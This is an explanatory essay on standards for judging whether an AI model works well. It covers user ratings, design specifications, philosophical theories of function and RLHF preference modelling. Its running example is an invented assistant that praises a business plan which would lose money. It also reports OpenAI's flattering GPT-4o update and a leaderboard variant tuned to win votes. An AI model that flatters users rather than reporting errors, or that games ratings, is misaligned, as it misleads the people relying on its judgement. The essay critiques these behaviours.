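# What it means for an AI system to function well: user satisfaction, design and inner workings as standards

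## What "working well" can mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer assistants to the public, and people use them for computer code, translations, medical explanations and sometimes just for company. Saying that an assistant functions well implies a standard, and the people who build, study, regulate and use assistants do not all use the same one. The disagreement matters in practice because developers adjust a model towards whatever they measure.

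The same reply can meet one standard and fail another, as this invented example shows. A woman who plans to sell packed lunches to offices pastes her business plan into an AI assistant and asks whether it is sound. The plan prices each lunch at £6.50 and gives the cost as £3.10, but that covers only the ingredients. A later page lists another 60p a lunch for packaging and £3.50 for delivery. The true cost is £7.20, so she would lose 70p on every lunch. The assistant calls the plan thorough and well judged, and suggests a launch discount. She is delighted and clicks the thumbs-up button.

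People could agree on every fact about this exchange and still disagree about whether the assistant worked well. The customer thinks it did. A manager at the company that made it might first look up what the company had written about users' mistakes. An engineer might ask whether the model added up the costs and praised the plan anyway, or never added them up. Her accountant would say that anyone who agrees to appraise a plan has to check the sums.

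### Good as a what?

Part of the trouble lies in the logic of the word "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguished predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative because "this is a red book" can be split into "this is a book" and "this is red". "Big" is attributive because "this is a big flea" can't be split in the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, and he offers a test with a distant car. If one observer can see that the object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car.

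"Good" needs a noun that supplies a standard. Geach's example is the hygrometer, an instrument for measuring humidity. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't yet know what "good hygrometer" means, only how to find out. Some Oxford philosophers of his day argued that because a good knife and a good stomach have different virtues, "good" must mainly commend things rather than describe them. Geach replied with an analogy. You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has a definite square. Similarly, what makes a knife good depends on what knives are, regardless of anyone's tastes.

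Geach says that a person who wants an A will normally choose one that he *thinks* good. The woman's thumbs-up is likewise evidence that she thought the reply was good, but whether it was good is a separate question. The word "reply" also gives little indication of which standard to judge it by. The reply may have been excellent encouragement for a nervous founder, but it was a bad appraisal of the plan. Geach similarly notes that a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act, even though a tennis stroke is a human act.

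Critics have disputed Geach's claim that "good" and "bad" always mean good or bad of a kind. A person can think a nuclear missile is bad while granting that it is a very good missile, and "bad" in that thought doesn't seem to mean bad as a missile. The objection looks right, but it doesn't affect the part of Geach's argument that matters here. Anyone who says an assistant works well is rating it as a certain kind of thing, and needs to say what that kind of thing is for.

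### Three accounts of function

Philosophers have argued for decades about what determines a thing's purpose: for example, why a screwdriver is for turning screws.

The obvious answer is that its maker meant it to turn screws, which makes this its intended function. In Karen Neander's version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, it is enough that the designer believes or hopes that the thing will have the desired effect and selects it for that purpose. That lets in too much. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The intention is there, and the result is still no spacecraft. De Ridder prefers a more demanding theory, which Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, build around what they call a use plan: a series of considered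 actions, involving objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, one puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and so on, and the percolator gets its function from its part in that plan. On their theory a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object when she meets all of these conditions:

- she believes that the object has the relevant capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it;
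- she can justify those beliefs;
- she has passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer held the beliefs.

The history of selection and communication is what separates a car's function of carrying people from its noise and its exhaust fumes.

One object can belong to several plans. People take aspirin occasionally in a high dose for pain, or daily in a low dose against blood clots, and Houkes and Vermaas accept that the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other. They also concede that mobile phones and electronic organisers are hard to fit into their account, because such devices belong to many definite plans, or don't clearly belong to any. A general-purpose assistant is even harder to fit. If the maker's instructions amount to little more than "ask it anything", they hardly contain a goal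 by which to judge a reply about lunches.

Another tradition defines a thing's function by its history, and calls this its selected function. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Ruth Millikan developed the idea into a theory of copying. In her theory, an artefact is supposed to do whatever its ancestors did that led people to keep reproducing them. Today's screwdrivers exist because earlier ones turned screws and manufacturers copied them. The theory also accounts for failure. A screwdriver with a snapped tip still belongs to that line of copies, so it is still for turning screws. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* emphasizes that a device may be unable to perform its proper function.

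New inventions are harder for a historical theory to explain because they have no ancestors. Millikan answers that they get their function from whatever produced them. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been, but the shade is still for camouflage because the mechanism behind it exists to produce camouflage. She argues that human intentions work the same way, so a gadget that someone intended as a can opener is for opening cans even if it never opens one. Language models also have a history of selection, since training keeps the adjustments that raise a score, but people disagree about which function this gives a model.

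In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins defines a part's function by what it contributes to the system that contains it, without reference to its designer or history. Philosophers now call this contribution the part's causal role. Relative to an analysis of how a system *s* does something, a part *x* has the function of doing F if and only if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis adequately explains what *s* can do partly by appeal to that capacity of *x*. Cummins uses an assembly line as an illustration. Each station does many things, and its function is the one we cite when we explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes several products, a worker's skill can be essential for one and unused for another. Similarly, a screwdriver in a decorator's bag may have the function of a lever, relative to an account of how the decorator opens tins of paint.

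Cummins leaves designers out for a reason he gives in a footnote. He thinks it would be inappropriate to appeal to a designer's purpose for some things, including complex computers, because their real and intended functions may well differ. His approach gives an uncomfortable result for the lunch plan. The assistant's praise may have a function, and perform it perfectly, in an explanation of how the company keeps its subscribers, but it has none in an explanation of how the woman makes sound decisions about money. Cummins does say that the analyses worth having are the interesting ones, which explain a sophisticated capacity by organising much simpler ones. But that standard measures how much an analysis explains, and gives no reason to care more about the woman's decisions than about the company's subscriptions.

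Causal role has a second drawback as a standard. Cummins holds that a thing must be able to pump to have the function of pumping. On this view, a screwdriver with a snapped tip has lost its function, so it is hard to say that it is failing at anything.

### When a failure is a malfunction

Intended function does better here, and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker used it to define malfunction. Her paper *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* appeared in Houkes and Vermaas's collection *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (2009). Something is a malfunction of an artefact, she proposes, if and only if it meets two conditions:

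- it is a failure to perform the artefact's intended function, where performing that function is physically possible;
- it occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under the conditions for which its makers designed it.

Each clause excludes something. Baker does not count a perpetual motion machine's failure as a malfunction, because no such machine could work. She says the same of an amulet that does not harm its owner's enemies. A car that won't start because its tank is empty has not malfunctioned, since nobody designed it to run without fuel. Nor has a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old. Faulty design does count as a source of malfunction, so a car can malfunction even if it matches its drawings exactly. Baker's example is the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank exploded on impact.

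Toyoshima and Jansen still use the definition in *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (2025), as their example of a theory on which a particular object malfunctions, rather than a type. They also repeat a distinction from Jansen's earlier work. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug *has* a malfunction even while it sits unused in the garage, but it *is malfunctioning* only when someone tries to start it and can't. By analogy, an assistant disposed to praise bad plans would have its fault before the woman ever opened it, and would keep it through any number of conversations in which the plans happened to be good, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that the fault is absent.

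Under Baker's definition, whether the assistant malfunctioned in the lunch plan case depends on its intended function. The assistant could easily add three numbers, and the woman was a competent operator who asked a plain question and supplied the whole document. (Had she left out the page with the delivery costs, the case would look more like the car with the empty tank.) The reply was therefore a malfunction if the makers meant the assistant to give accurate appraisals. If they meant it to bring her back the next day, it did not malfunction, even if the lunch plan fails.

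Not everyone thinks a thing's makers decide its function. Beth Preston, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places at the opposite end of the field from Neander's, points out that people stand potted plants on dinner plates and stack plates on tofu to press the water out. Plates function well in these jobs, whatever the potter intended. A defender of designers can answer that these are side uses and that plates are still for food, and Preston herself distinguishes a thing's proper function from such extra ones. Her deeper point is that intentions depend on the surrounding culture. People can intend to use a plate as a saucer for a pot only if their culture already has both plates and potted plants, and potters intend to make plates because they live among people who eat from them. On her account, purposes and functions come out of the same social process, so the designer's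 intention can't be the independent source of the function. De Ridder, who gives designers far more authority, also allows that a group of users can establish a function once their new use has gradually become standard.

Applied to assistants, the argument implies that if enough people bring their business plans to an assistant, appraising plans becomes one of its purposes, and the company can't deny responsibility for it by saying it only meant to provide conversation. But the same reasoning makes reassurance one of the assistant's purposes if enough people come for that.

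### Verification and validation

Engineers have two terms for a practical version of this split. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, the written statement of how it is meant to behave. Validation checks whether the product serves the need for which somebody wanted it. Suppose a firm of electricians orders screwdrivers, and the drawing gives the width of the blade and the hardness of the steel but omits the insulated handle. Screwdrivers made exactly to the drawing would pass verification but fail validation, because an electrician who touched a live terminal with one could get a shock.

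Whether the reply to the lunch plan passes verification depends on the specification. The reply passes if the specification only tells the assistant to be warm about users' projects, but fails if it tells the assistant to point out errors that would cost the user money. Validation depends on whether the reply met the woman's need, which could mean what she hoped to hear, that the plan was good, or what she needed to know, that it would lose money. A researcher would probably report success after surveying users a minute after the reply, but not after checking their bank accounts a year later.

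Both of those researchers would be applying an external criterion, which means testing a system by how it affects people outside it or how they receive it. An internal criterion tests the system by its own structure, meaning its reasoning steps, its representations or the objective it pursues. The distinction rarely matters for simple tools, but it may matter a good deal for language models, because two models can produce the same praise by different routes. One might never connect the delivery costs with the price, while the other makes the connection but leaves the costs out of its answer. The two models would need different repairs, and we would expect different mistakes from them in future.

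### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they have a model predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no settled habit of answering questions. The developers instill that habit through fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on a smaller set of example conversations that show the manner they want. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces responses, some process scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A program can score a response by checking whether a piece of code runs or a sum is correct. Another model can grade the response against a written specification. A reward model, trained to predict which response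 people would prefer, can stand in for human raters. Developers can also use approval signals from the product itself, meaning any record of users' liking, such as the woman's thumbs-up. If they do, her click, together with a great many others, helps to form the next version of the assistant.

### Four standards

Four standards compete to say whether the assistant served her well.

- **User satisfaction:** an assistant works well when the people who use it say or signal that its responses were good.
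- **Conformity to a design:** it works well when it behaves as its makers intended and specified.
- **Soundness of the inner workings:** it works well when its reasoning, its representations and the objective it pursues are in order, and not just the reply that comes out at the end.
- **The role and the user's interests:** an assistant that takes on the job of an adviser works well when it does what a good adviser has to do and serves the client's real interests, whether or not she enjoys the answer.

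## The view that users are the judges

The simplest of the four standards makes the user the judge. If the woman with the lunch plan liked the reply, the assistant worked well, because it was working for her. That verdict seems weak in her case because we know about the delivery costs she overlooked. But a company looking through a million conversations usually knows much less than its users about what they were trying to do.

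John Stuart Mill made the general argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Suppose the woman's brother has offered to deliver the lunches for free, and she only wants to know whether the plan is clear enough to show him. A warning about delivery costs would be no use to her, though the next person to ask the same question might need one. The people who write the assistant's rules can't tell the two users apart, but each user knows what she needs.

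Mill opposed paternalism, which means overruling people for their own good. An adult who asks for a gentle answer, or a blunt one, or a short one without caveats, has some claim to get it. A company that thinks it knows better imposes its taste on many people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in spring 2025, concedes part of this, saying that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default could capture every preference.

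Mill allowed an exception that fits the lunch plan fairly well. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, because the man wants to cross and doesn't want to fall into the river. The woman wants a business that makes money, and telling her that she would lose 70p on every lunch would help her get one. A defender of the user's authority can therefore want the AI to tell her. But the defender must then accept that a thumbs-up from someone who doesn't know about the loss is poor evidence of what she wants.

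Designers have blind spots too, because they test for the problems they have thought of, on the tasks they expect. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that one of its biggest lessons was how people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Checking the assistant against a design that hardly mentioned such conversations would not have shown how important they were.

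### Fitness for use

Manufacturers had a version of this argument long before language models existed. ASQ's *Quality Glossary* lists rival definitions of quality from two consultants, Joseph Juran's "fitness for use" and Philip Crosby's "conformance to requirements." According to Quality Digest, their contemporary W. Edwards Deming held that only the customer's definition mattered.

In *Juran on Quality by Design*, Juran calls conformance to specification a dangerous definition of quality for managers, because specifications stay fixed while quality is "a moving target". His example is office copying. Companies used carbon paper and mimeograph stencils until the photocopier let them copy straight from an original. A manufacturer could not now sell a mimeograph machine, even one that never failed.

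Juran thinks "quality" means both features that meet customers' needs and freedom from deficiencies, and he doubts that any short phrase, including "fitness for use", can cover both. He also defines customers broadly, as anyone the product affects, including regulators and the public.

Software engineers have turned the same idea into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25019 (ISO, 2023), which defines "quality-in-use" as the extent to which a system, in a specified context of use, meets or exceeds stakeholders' needs to achieve specified beneficial goals. The context consists of the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. A system can therefore have high quality-in-use in one setting and low quality-in-use in another without any change to its code. The standard replaced a 2011 model, and one of the main changes was to specify who, besides direct users, a system can influence.

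This criterion is external, but it is much broader than user ratings. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019* summarises the model as having three parts: beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Satisfaction is only one element of usability, alongside effectiveness and efficiency, and usability is only one element of beneficialness. The reply to the lunch plan would do well on satisfaction and badly on freedom from economic risk. The engineering tradition therefore supports judging a product by what happens to people when they use it, much more than by whether they say they are pleased. This broader test is harder to apply, so engineers have had to develop ways to measure it. *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use* proposes methods for beneficialness and acceptability, two characteristics that were new in the 2023 model.

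### Satisfaction and engagement

Companies mostly rely on measures that are easier to collect. Some track user satisfaction, and others track engagement, meaning how much people use a product. Satisfaction and engagement often rise together, since people return to things that help them, but one can be high while the other is low. A user who gets the right answer in one message and leaves is satisfied despite low engagement, whereas an hour spent turning a bad reply into working code counts as high engagement even though the user is probably angry.

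| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One person's reaction to one reply, usually moments after reading it | Users who never click, the reason for the click, and errors the user hasn't noticed |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies a person prefers | How strong the preference is and, unless there is a button for it, whether both replies are bad |
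| Survey | What people say about the product when someone asks, sometimes over weeks or months | People who don't answer, and which replies formed their opinion |
| Retention | How many users return after a given time | Whether they return because of usefulness, habit, an employer's subscription or the lack of an alternative |
| Session length | How long people stay in one sitting | Whether they spent the time on progress, on enjoyment or on repairing mistakes |

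Even the crude measures are informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Engagement also has some standing in quality engineering. ISO/IEC 25010, a companion standard on the product itself, includes "user engagement" among its quality characteristics (ISO, 2023). Still, retention and session length are evidence about what people do, and a further argument is needed to show whether the assistant did them any good.

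### How an A/B test decides a release

Companies combine these measures in an A/B test. They assign users at random to two groups, give one group the current model and the other the candidate, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change of model.

In an invented example, two groups of 10,000 people each rate one reply per person. The current model gets a thumbs-up from 80% of its group and the candidate from 82% of its group. With groups of that size, luck would typically produce a gap of about half a percentage point, so a two-point gap is strong evidence that people like the candidate better. The company would then look at the other measures. If more people also chose the candidate's replies in side-by-side comparisons, and no fewer came back the following week, most product managers would want to release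 it.

In a 2025 account, OpenAI describes how it decides whether to release a model. The company first puts a candidate through fixed test questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and safety checks. It then runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The A/B results are not the only basis for the decision, but they can outweigh other evidence, as they did in April 2025 when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite the doubts of some expert testers. It withdrew the update within days.

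A defender of user judgement would say that A/B tests are still the best evidence available, because the people in them bring their own tasks and use the product as they normally would. Staff trying out a model in the office can't do either. But an A/B test can only find differences in what the company chose to record. OpenAI said afterwards that its tests had lacked the signals that would have exposed the update's fault.

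### Learning values from choices

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, rely on people's choices for a separate reason. They think human values are too complicated to write down.

It is hard to write a rule for appraising business plans. "Point out errors" would allow a reply that lists forty spelling mistakes before an error in the delivery costs. "Start with the most important errors" doesn't specify what counts as important, or to whom. Each correction to the rule requires another. Yet most people who read two appraisals can say which is better, even if they couldn't have written the rule. The proposal is therefore to collect many such judgements and use a program to find the pattern in them.

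Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that this could work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one experiment they wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot the movement.

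In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models in its InstructGPT paper. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used its scores to train the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The result supported the argument from choices, since learning what people wanted had improved the replies more than making the model over a hundred times larger. But the judges were contractors following OpenAI's instructions, and they didn't need the replies themselves. The company learned from their choices what an onlooker would think of a reply, which may differ from what the person who needed it would think.

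People's choices have since become one of several training signals. In a 2025 account, OpenAI says its reward signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's specification, and whether users like them. It also says that the weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. Someone has to choose those weights, including the weight on user feedback, which the feedback itself can't determine.

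### From choices to a reward

To train on choices, developers have to turn "she preferred A to B" into a score. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a number *r*, the reward, and says that the probability of a person choosing reply A over reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance. As A's lead grows, its chance rises towards 100% without getting there.

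Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the lunch plan. Reply A praises the plan and reply B points out the missing costs. Sixty people choose A. The odds in favour of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and rearranging the formula shows that the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Only the gap between two rewards affects the prediction, so rewards of 0.41 and 0 give the same prediction as rewards of 10.41 and 10. The gaps also add up. If A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, and B's is 0.41 higher than that of a third reply, C, then A's is 0.82 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that about 69% of people will choose A over C.

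A reward model extends this to replies that nobody has compared. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. For each recorded choice, the training algorithm uses the formula to calculate the probability that the person would pick the reply they did, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. After training on many thousands of choices, the model can score new replies to new questions.

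The score gap of 0.41 in favour of praise doesn't show who was better placed to judge. It could arise because all 100 people found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards praise. It could also arise because 60 people who had never run a business preferred praise, while the other 40 were accountants who saw at once that the plan would lose money. Training then steers the system towards the replies that score highest, so a modest majority can end up shaping nearly every reply.

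### Public rankings

Public rankings of models use the same formula. The best-known, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena before taking its current name in January 2026. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out the method, also examined the questions and votes for diversity and quality.

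Arena fits one *r* to each model rather than to each reply, and scales the values so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. A 60/40 split corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena may favor a model for the style of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024) by adding style to the rating formula. Alongside the two models' strengths, they included differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, and divided the difference between two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

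Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. A year later, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) made a similar correction for emojis and emotional tone. Both analyses come with the warning that they are only observational. An answer may be longer because it shows the steps of a calculation, in which case the correction removes some substance along with the style.

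If people like long answers with plenty of headings, anyone who thinks that users are the judges also has to explain why the correction should subtract that preference. Li and colleagues admit that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. The subtraction seems hard to justify without some idea of what an answer is for, which the votes don't provide.

In April 2025 the ranking included a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to win votes, which was not the version the public could download. The site's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" what it had submitted (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version and changed their rules.

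Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a broader complaint. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, that companies could publish their best score and withhold the others, and that some companies received far more of the site's data than others, which they could use to tune models to its visitors' preferences. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a margin of error of ten points either way. The highest-scoring variant will on average score about ten points above its true strength. Willison thought the paper described a classic case of gaming a leaderboard, but he also noted its disclosure that some of its authors had submitted their own models.

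People kept using Arena despite all this. Arena says that by June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, with annualized revenue of $100 million. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the revenue comes from a paid evaluation service, whose intended customers include AI laboratories. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. It also nudges users to continue with the model they have just preferred, so that their choice has a small consequence for them.

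By November 2026 the leading models had similar scores on Arena. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in the week of 9 to 15 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table with 1526 points and the tenth model had 1497. With a 29-point gap, visitors would choose the leader over the tenth model about 54% of the time. OpenAI had no model in the top ten, although its GPT-6 Astra came fifth in the table for web development. IT之家 notes that the scores reflect preference and are not a test of ability.

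Arena's records also show how people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Individual voters also became harsher, so the arrival of new voters can't fully explain the rise. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

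A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but visitors rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6% of the time, compared with 19.4%). The natural explanation is that people judge an answer against their expectations, which better models had raised. A company that tracked only reported satisfaction would have concluded that fifteen months of work had produced no improvement. Comparisons between models showed the improvement much more clearly, which is a good reason to prefer side-by-side choices and A/B tests to ratings from different years.

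### What if users get it wrong?

Critics say that users are easy to fool, and the lunch plan seems to prove it. The usual reply is that bad products eventually lose their users. According to Juran, the first sale of an ordinary product depends mostly on its features, because the customer doesn't yet know its deficiencies. Later sales depend heavily on the deficiencies she has found while using it. Chen and colleagues cite similar evidence from research on information systems, which found that people keep using a system when it confirms their expectations.

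The reply is convincing for faults that users notice. If the code an assistant writes doesn't run, the programmer finds out within a minute and can try a competitor. The reply is less convincing for the woman with the lunches. Her bank balance will show her that something is wrong, but she may blame the price of petrol and remember the assistant as her only source of encouragement in a difficult year. The assistant will lose her as a customer over the bad appraisal only if she discovers the loss, traces it to the appraisal, and has a better alternative.

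Defenders of the user's authority also argue that the remedy for poor feedback is better feedback. OpenAI took this approach after withdrawing its update in 2025. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, to let users choose among several personalities, and to look for broader, democratic ways of collecting opinions on how ChatGPT should behave by default. On this view, the thumbs-up misled the company because it came a minute after the reply, before the woman had sold any lunches. She would still be the judge if someone asked her again after three months of trading, with the accounts in front of her, but she would probably give a different answer.

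## The view that the design is the standard

Someone who takes the design as the standard judges a system by whether it does what its makers meant it to do, and treats its popularity as a separate matter. If the assistant's makers wrote that it should point out costly mistakes, its praise for the woman's lunch plan was a fault from the start, and we can tell this without waiting three months for her accounts. The praise would still be a fault if she stayed delighted with it for years.

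Philip Crosby, who was in charge of quality at the conglomerate ITT, gave this idea its best-known form in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He thought that managers who equated quality with goodness or luxury could never manage it, because they couldn't tell whether they had achieved it. So he defined quality as conformance to requirements. He wrote that a Cadillac and a Pinto are both quality cars if each meets all the requirements for its model. If buyers want carpets instead of rubber mats, the requirements should include carpets.

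Using the design as the standard makes products predictable. A firm that builds a bookkeeping service on another company's model needs to know how the model will handle a faulty invoice next month, and it can't learn this from a high average rating. Developers also retrain their models often, and customers can hold each new version to a written specification even if most of the model's parameters have changed. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) treats retraining as part of the nature of AI systems and argues that two versions are the same system only if they share a technical function and meet the same criteria of trustworthiness to a compatible degree.

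Treating the design as the standard also lets people call a popular system defective. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for publishing a specification because a clear target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". In February 2025, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI wrote that its models should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". By that rule, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was defective when it came out, however well it had done in A/B tests. The rule didn't stop the release because nobody had turned it into a test that the update had to pass.

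### Dysfunction and misfunction

A defective product may have a fault in the object itself or in its design. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two ways an object can go wrong. It *dysfunctions* when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of objects of its type, like an old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. One of their examples is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

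A misfunction differs from an ordinary drawback in being avoidable. We don't say that petrol cars misfunction when they pollute, because they can't burn petrol without producing exhaust. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor does misfunction, since other ovens cook without doing so. Floridi and colleagues add that exhaust may come to count as a misfunction as clean cars become available at a similar price.

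Floridi and colleagues then argue that software can't dysfunction. One screwdriver can be worse than others of its type because its steel is softer, but two copies of a program contain the same instructions, so neither can be worse than the other unless the hardware fails. If a programmer who wants to multiply *x* by *y* types a plus sign by mistake, every copy will return 7 instead of 12 when given 3 and 4. In their view, every copy works correctly for the design it has, and the mistake is the programmer's. They add that the program as a type doesn't dysfunction either, because a type that can't do its job is badly designed. They give a real example from 2008, when a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as one of the computer's start-up files. Thousands of machines would not start, and any copy of the patch would have caused the same problem.

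They do allow that a type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, if it meets these conditions:

- using copies of it typically produces some side effect;
- the side effect gives people a reason not to use it;
- comparable software with the same function could, in principle, exist without the side effect.

Even then, they say, the fault always results from an error in the design or specification. This contradicts Millikan, who holds that the members of any functional category can be defective.

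An assistant that answers questions correctly but adds praise to every answer appears to meet all three conditions, as long as a comparable assistant could leave the praise out. If training inevitably produced flattery, as burning petrol produces exhaust, the flattery would only be a drawback. The lunch plan is a worse case because the woman got praise instead of the appraisal she had asked for, so the praise was not a side effect.

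### From written code to trained models

Part of the argument applies easily to AI models. Copies of a trained model share the same numbers, much as copies of a program share the same instructions. Replies vary because the software picks words partly at random, but every copy works from the same odds. When some users get worse answers than others from nominally the same model, the cause can lie outside the model. In September 2025 Anthropic traced several weeks of poor answers from its assistant, Claude, to three faults in its infrastructure. One was a bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. Floridi and colleagues also discuss a case of a compiler bug, and they attribute the malfunction to the compiler.

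Their claim that software always satisfies its design is harder to apply to a trained model, because more than one thing could count as the model's design. Adapting their stages of production to a trained model shows where it differs from other software.

| Stage | Program for multiplying | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Return the product of two numbers | Point out errors that would cost the user money |
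| Design | Take *x* and *y* and multiply them | Choose the data, the scoring method and the training algorithm |
| Implementation | A programmer writes the code | A training run sets billions of numbers |
| Execution | Copies run on people's computers | Copies run on the company's servers |

Nobody wrote the praise for the lunch plan into the model's code the way somebody typed the plus sign. If the model's design is its parameters, then anything it does satisfies the design, and the claim that the design is the standard becomes empty. If the design is the written specification, the model can violate it even when all the code people wrote is correct.

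OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its specification. A rule may be newer than the model's training. Training may accidentally teach something contrary to the rules. Real use includes situations that no training covers. And a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Ordinary software can have that last fault too. The program with the plus sign would pass a test that used only 2 and 2. A programmer who suspected a mistake could open the file and find the plus sign, but the developers of a large model usually can't find such a clear cause. The people who chose the data and the scoring method and decided to release the model are still responsible for it, though their fault will usually be poor testing rather than a typing mistake like the programmer's.

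A chatbot's false statement may not be a failure of the system. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) separate three terms from software engineering. An error is a general flaw in the development of the software, a bug occurs when the software doesn't run as the programmers intended, and an issue is any problem in developing or using it. They argue that a chatbot's false statements are best called issues. The hardware and code are typically fine, but the model hasn't learned the patterns that accurate answers need. They think calling this an error would be misleading, because a language model's strengths come from finding general patterns and it is designed to work "most of the time". It is bound to make mistakes about facts that fit those patterns badly.

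This seems right about many isolated falsehoods. Floridi and colleagues similarly say that an anti-aircraft missile can be in good order and still miss its target, and that it dysfunctions only if it can't hit it. But a disposition to praise bad plans is more like a missile that always veers to the left. Designing a system to be right most of the time doesn't excuse mistakes that all go in the same direction, especially when they favor what the user hopes for.

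Pantsar and Fabry also list factual accuracy among the things a chatbot is supposed to achieve, so a false statement is a failure by the design standard even if it was inevitable. But they explain the "desired" patterns as those that developers think are most likely to satisfy users. If developers are aiming for that, judging a chatbot by its design leads to the same verdicts as letting users judge it. Whether the two views differ in practice depends on what developers write down.

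### Two written designs

OpenAI first published its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. The spec ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which nobody else can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something different. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and the law.

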